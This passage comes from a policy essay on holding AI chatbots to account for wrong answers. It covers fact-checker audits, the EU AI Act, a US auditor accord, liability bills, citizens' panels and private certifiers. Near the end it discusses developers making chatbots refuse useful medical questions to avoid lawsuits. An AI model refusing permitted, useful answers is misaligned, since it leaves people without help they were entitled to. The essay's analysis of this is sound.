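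Models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims about the most sensitive civic topics. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it. De la Fuente and colleagues found much the same faults in answers about American states, which suggests that chatbots are generally weak on local rules that change often.

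Because Full Fact repeats its questions daily, it can catch a chatbot that gives different answers on different days, which audits that ask each question once can't do. The drawback is that its list of questions is short. If a chatbot were wrong on 5 percent of all the questions people might ask about British public life, it would have about a one-in-three chance of getting 22 randomly chosen ones right. The Open Data Institute (ODI) took the opposite approach with CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs generated from the government's website. The ODI tested 11 models and found that wide variation in their performance undermined trust. A large automatic test can estimate an error rate, while fact-checkers who read a few answers closely can explain what went wrong.

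Full Fact needs nobody's permission to do this work, but it can't compel anyone to respond. It sees only the chatbots' answers, not developers' own tests. It guards against bias by letting anyone examine its questions and benchmark answers. Someone who thinks the charity has misjudged voter ID can point to the sentence they dispute, but a user can't do that with a developer's claim to have halved errors.

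Money is a bigger problem. In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended its funding of the charity, worth more than £1 million the previous year. Technology companies had supplied over a third of the charity's income for several years. Full Fact's published income list includes £365,622 from thousands of individual donors and the tax relief on their gifts, £522,632 from a Google.org fund for the charity's AI tools, and £373,510 from Meta for fact-checking. Olson would have expected a public benefit used by millions to raise less from them than from two companies. Losing Google's money makes Full Fact a more credible judge of Google's chatbot, but leaves it with less money for that work.

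### Formal channels in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created several bodies and procedures that outsiders can use. One is an advisory forum, whose members the European Commission appoints from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. The law requires a balance between commercial and noncommercial interests among members. The forum must meet at least twice a year, but it writes opinions at the request of the Commission or of the board that represents national governments. A consumer group with a seat can raise a subject at the forum's meetings but cannot make anyone act on it.

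The scientific panel has somewhat more power. Its members must be independent of AI developers, and the Commission invited applications for up to 60 places in June 2025. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model, the kind behind ChatGPT, poses a concrete risk across the whole Union, it can send the Commission an alert. It can also ask the Commission to demand documents from the developer. The Act's preamble includes harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content among the risks. The panel could therefore raise an alarm about chatbots that misinform voters across Europe, although a chatbot giving an outdated deadline in one country would probably not qualify.

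The Act also lets any person or organization complain to a national authority that someone has broken it, without showing that they were harmed. A nonprofit could therefore complain on the basis of an audit, which would remove one of the main obstacles for a diffuse interest. But the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy only from "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose among job applicants. A general chatbot that gives a voter the wrong election date would normally break no accuracy rule, so there would be no grounds for a complaint. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk duties until December 2027.

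Authorities have to take complaints into account, but unlike British regulators handling super-complaints, they have no fixed deadline for replying publicly. The Act also gives companies that build products on a general-purpose model, but not ordinary users, a specific right to complain to the Commission about the model's developer. This favors the smaller group, whose members each have more at stake, perhaps because those companies are more likely to have the technical evidence.

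The most open part of the process was drafting a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations signed up to take part in 2024, and independent experts led four working groups through three public drafts. Developers also had separate workshops with these experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, complained that this gave developers privileged access. The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed at least part of it, but Meta refused.

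The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It doesn't require them to assess ordinary wrong answers. Developers' workshops don't fully explain this omission, because the Act had already directed the code toward systemic risks. Anyone who wanted published error rates would have had to win the argument over the Act's focus years earlier, when few people used chatbots and no one was campaigning for them.

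### Auditors that developers hire

The United States has no equivalent law, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have promised to let outsiders examine their systems. They signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) In December the companies agreed on dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls, but the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work. By January 31, 2027, each company is to set minimum internal standards and aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

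Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the aim was to give people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend," as quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Auditors who check a system against its developer's intentions take those intentions as given. If a company decides to spend very little on each answer from a free chatbot, the system is working as intended even though it makes more errors as a result.

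The companies choose and pay the auditors, whose reports go to the companies' own boards. Evidence from pollution audits suggests that this arrangement makes audits much less accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when about 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

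A fund of that kind would be easy to set up for AI, since it would collect from only six companies. Full Fact reports that the head of Microsoft AI, whose company is not one of the six, told the BBC that auditors should have access to AI systems, report to outsiders such as regulators and academics, and not be embedded in the companies. The accord's published timetable does not require reporting to outsiders.

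The accord also connects the audits to politics. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead the task force behind it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also oversaw the 2026 proposal against ideological steering. If the task force later asked auditors to look for political slant, developers who wanted its goodwill would find it hard to refuse. The accord's emphasis on safety controls makes such a request less likely, but it also means nobody has hired these auditors to check whether answers are right.

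### Liability for injuries

The People-First Chatbot Bill relies on lawsuits instead of inspectors for enforcement. The Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay released it as a model for state legislatures in January 2026, with support from more than 70 organizations. These included labor groups, digital rights groups and groups founded by bereaved parents, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026) reports that legislators in seven states had introduced versions by July, when Democratic Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal one.

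The June 2026 text of the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) treats chatbots as products, like phone chargers and airbags. A company would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if it had taken all reasonable care. This is much stricter on companies than the negligence standard that Mark Walters failed to meet when he sued OpenAI for defamation. Many other proposals don't go as far. Most of the state laws and bills in Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) rely on attorneys general and civil penalties, though a significant minority let users sue. One of these bills, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, would let harmed users recover their actual damages and attorney's fees.

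Winters and colleagues propose a remedy for Olson's problem, but they apply it to privacy. A company that used someone's chats to target advertising would owe at least $5,000 per violation plus attorney's fees, and the user wouldn't have to prove a loss. Truth in Lending gave borrowers a similar right. Users could also collect up to $5,000 by default if a company implied that its chatbot was equivalent to a doctor or lawyer, or failed to tell them that it wasn't human, but the proposal sets no such amount for a wrong answer.

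A user misled by an answer would therefore have to rely on the general liability for injury. The bill doesn't define "injury", and courts in product cases usually expect physical harm or damage to property. A patient who took a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice would have a strong claim, but the voter who missed the deadline would probably have none. The bill would also require companies to publish quarterly assessments of the risk of death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use, but not figures on errors.

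Liability spreads the power to decide what is true across many courts. Each jury considers one answer and one injury, and a court in Ohio can disagree with a court in Texas, so no party could use the law to set a national position on vaccines. But the bill lets attorneys general write the rules for measuring risk, which gives elected officials some influence over what companies look for.

The main objection to strict liability for answers is that developers can also avoid it by making their chatbots refuse to answer. A company would pay for the harm done by wrong medical advice but not for the harm done by refusing to give any, which Wu and colleagues' medical tests suggest can be greater. Evans and colleagues' negligence standard would be easier on developers, but the cost of proving negligence deters people with small claims. Winters and colleagues would rather spare victims that expense.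 Whether they are right depends on how often fear of lawsuits would lead developers to make chatbots refuse useful questions, which nobody has measured.

### Citizens' panels

Legislators, auditors and judges would all have to decide which errors matter most. Developers have tried asking the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, to help write principles for an AI system. They named the project Collective Constitutional AI after the constitution, a written list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. Participants wrote 1,127 statements on the online platform Polis and cast more than 38,000 votes on them.

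Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike, two in this case, and the researchers favored statements that both groups supported. Leaving aside a small correction for statements with few votes, the score is

score = p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>

where p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the shares of each group that agree. Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100. A statement that wins 90 percent of A and 40 percent of B has 85 percent support overall but scores 0.36. One that wins 70 percent of each group has less support overall and scores 0.49, so it ranks higher. A party with a large majority can't simply vote its own version of the truth into the list.

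About half of the ideas in the public's list matched those in Anthropic's constitution, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The researchers trained one model on each list. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias. The public's emphasis on objectivity did not measurably improve the model's knowledge, which is unsurprising because adding a principle does not give a model new facts.

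In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Andrew Konya and colleagues asked Americans to help write guidelines for how chatbots should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. The process took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people. Between 75 and 81 percent supported the resulting guidelines, and support was at least 70 percent among members of each party. This suggests that an advocate for accuracy might be able to address even vaccines, since people who disagree about them may still agree on how a chatbot should handle questions about them. But general guidelines are easier to agree on than a ruling about a particular answer.

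Later trials reached more countries. In late 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Most accepted chatbots that remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

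These exercises have changed models a little. Anthropic added one principle from the 2023 project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI found that people mostly agreed with its Model Spec. Where they didn't, it revised some passages and turned down other suggestions. None of these changes was about getting ordinary facts right. In each case the company paid for the exercise, framed the questions and decided what to do with the results.

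Panel members have more reason to inform themselves than they would in an election or a comment period, because one person's vote on a panel of 100 might well matter and organizers usually pay people to attend. Nobody has to join a group or give money, and lobbyists can't fill the panel with supporters because organizers select members at random. But members go home when the panel ends, while developers' staff continue to deal with whoever carries out the recommendations.

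Panels might therefore do more good choosing what auditors should test than writing principles for developers. Members could rank subjects, such as voting rules, drug interactions or benefit claims, and an auditor would score chatbots' answers against official or expert sources. Requiring agreement across opposing groups would keep the choice from becoming partisan, but it would also exclude some subjects on which errors are dangerous, because a topic can be scientifically settled and still politically divisive.

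### Competing private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that the government authorize several private organizations, rather than a single public body, to certify developers of the most advanced AI. A developer could choose to join one and meet its standards. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, under government supervision meant to keep them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

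Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and would face pressure from many special interests, because AI affects nearly every occupation. Rules on accuracy would be vulnerable to this pressure. A medical association could ask the regulator to restrict chatbots' answers about health, and lawyers could ask the same for wills. Both could sincerely say they were protecting the public from errors, while the restrictions also protected their members' incomes. Because developers update their models almost weekly, Ball would regulate the company and its practices instead of each model, which would solve the problem of certificates going out of date.

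Competition among certifiers would help keep any single body from defining truth. If one certifier leaned left, a developer or a group of users could choose another, and no election would change all of them at once. Evans and colleagues' idea of several standards of varying strictness would fit easily into this system.

But developers are also a special interest, and Ball's certifiers would depend on them for business. A certifier that demanded expensive checking could lose much of its income if one developer left for an easier rival, and the factories in Gujarat show how auditors behave when the companies they inspect choose them. Ball relies on the government to stop this, but the officials supervising certifiers would face the same lobbying as a central regulator, with less public attention. Competing interests can also be an advantage, because they keep any one of them from dominating.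 An agency that hears from doctors, election officials, publishers and librarians may be harder for developers to capture than a certifier that hears mostly from developers.

Ball's plan was also designed for harms other than wrong answers. It mainly targets physical harm and loss of property, through fraud or cyberattacks for example, and a chatbot that misinforms its own user has not been misused. Ball would let legislators add other harms if they also added protection from the matching lawsuits. If they added inaccuracy, users would give up very little, because small losses and contract terms already keep nearly all of them out of court. But developers would have little reason to accept inspections in return for protection from lawsuits that users rarely file.

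If a law like the People-First bill imposed stricter liability for wrong answers, developers would want protection from lawsuits. Legislators could offer it only to companies that let an independent auditor, paid from a common fund, publish their error rates on questions with official answers. Consumer groups would have to accept a limit on lawsuits that they have worked hard to make possible, and developers would have to accept that rivals and reporters could quote their error rates against them.
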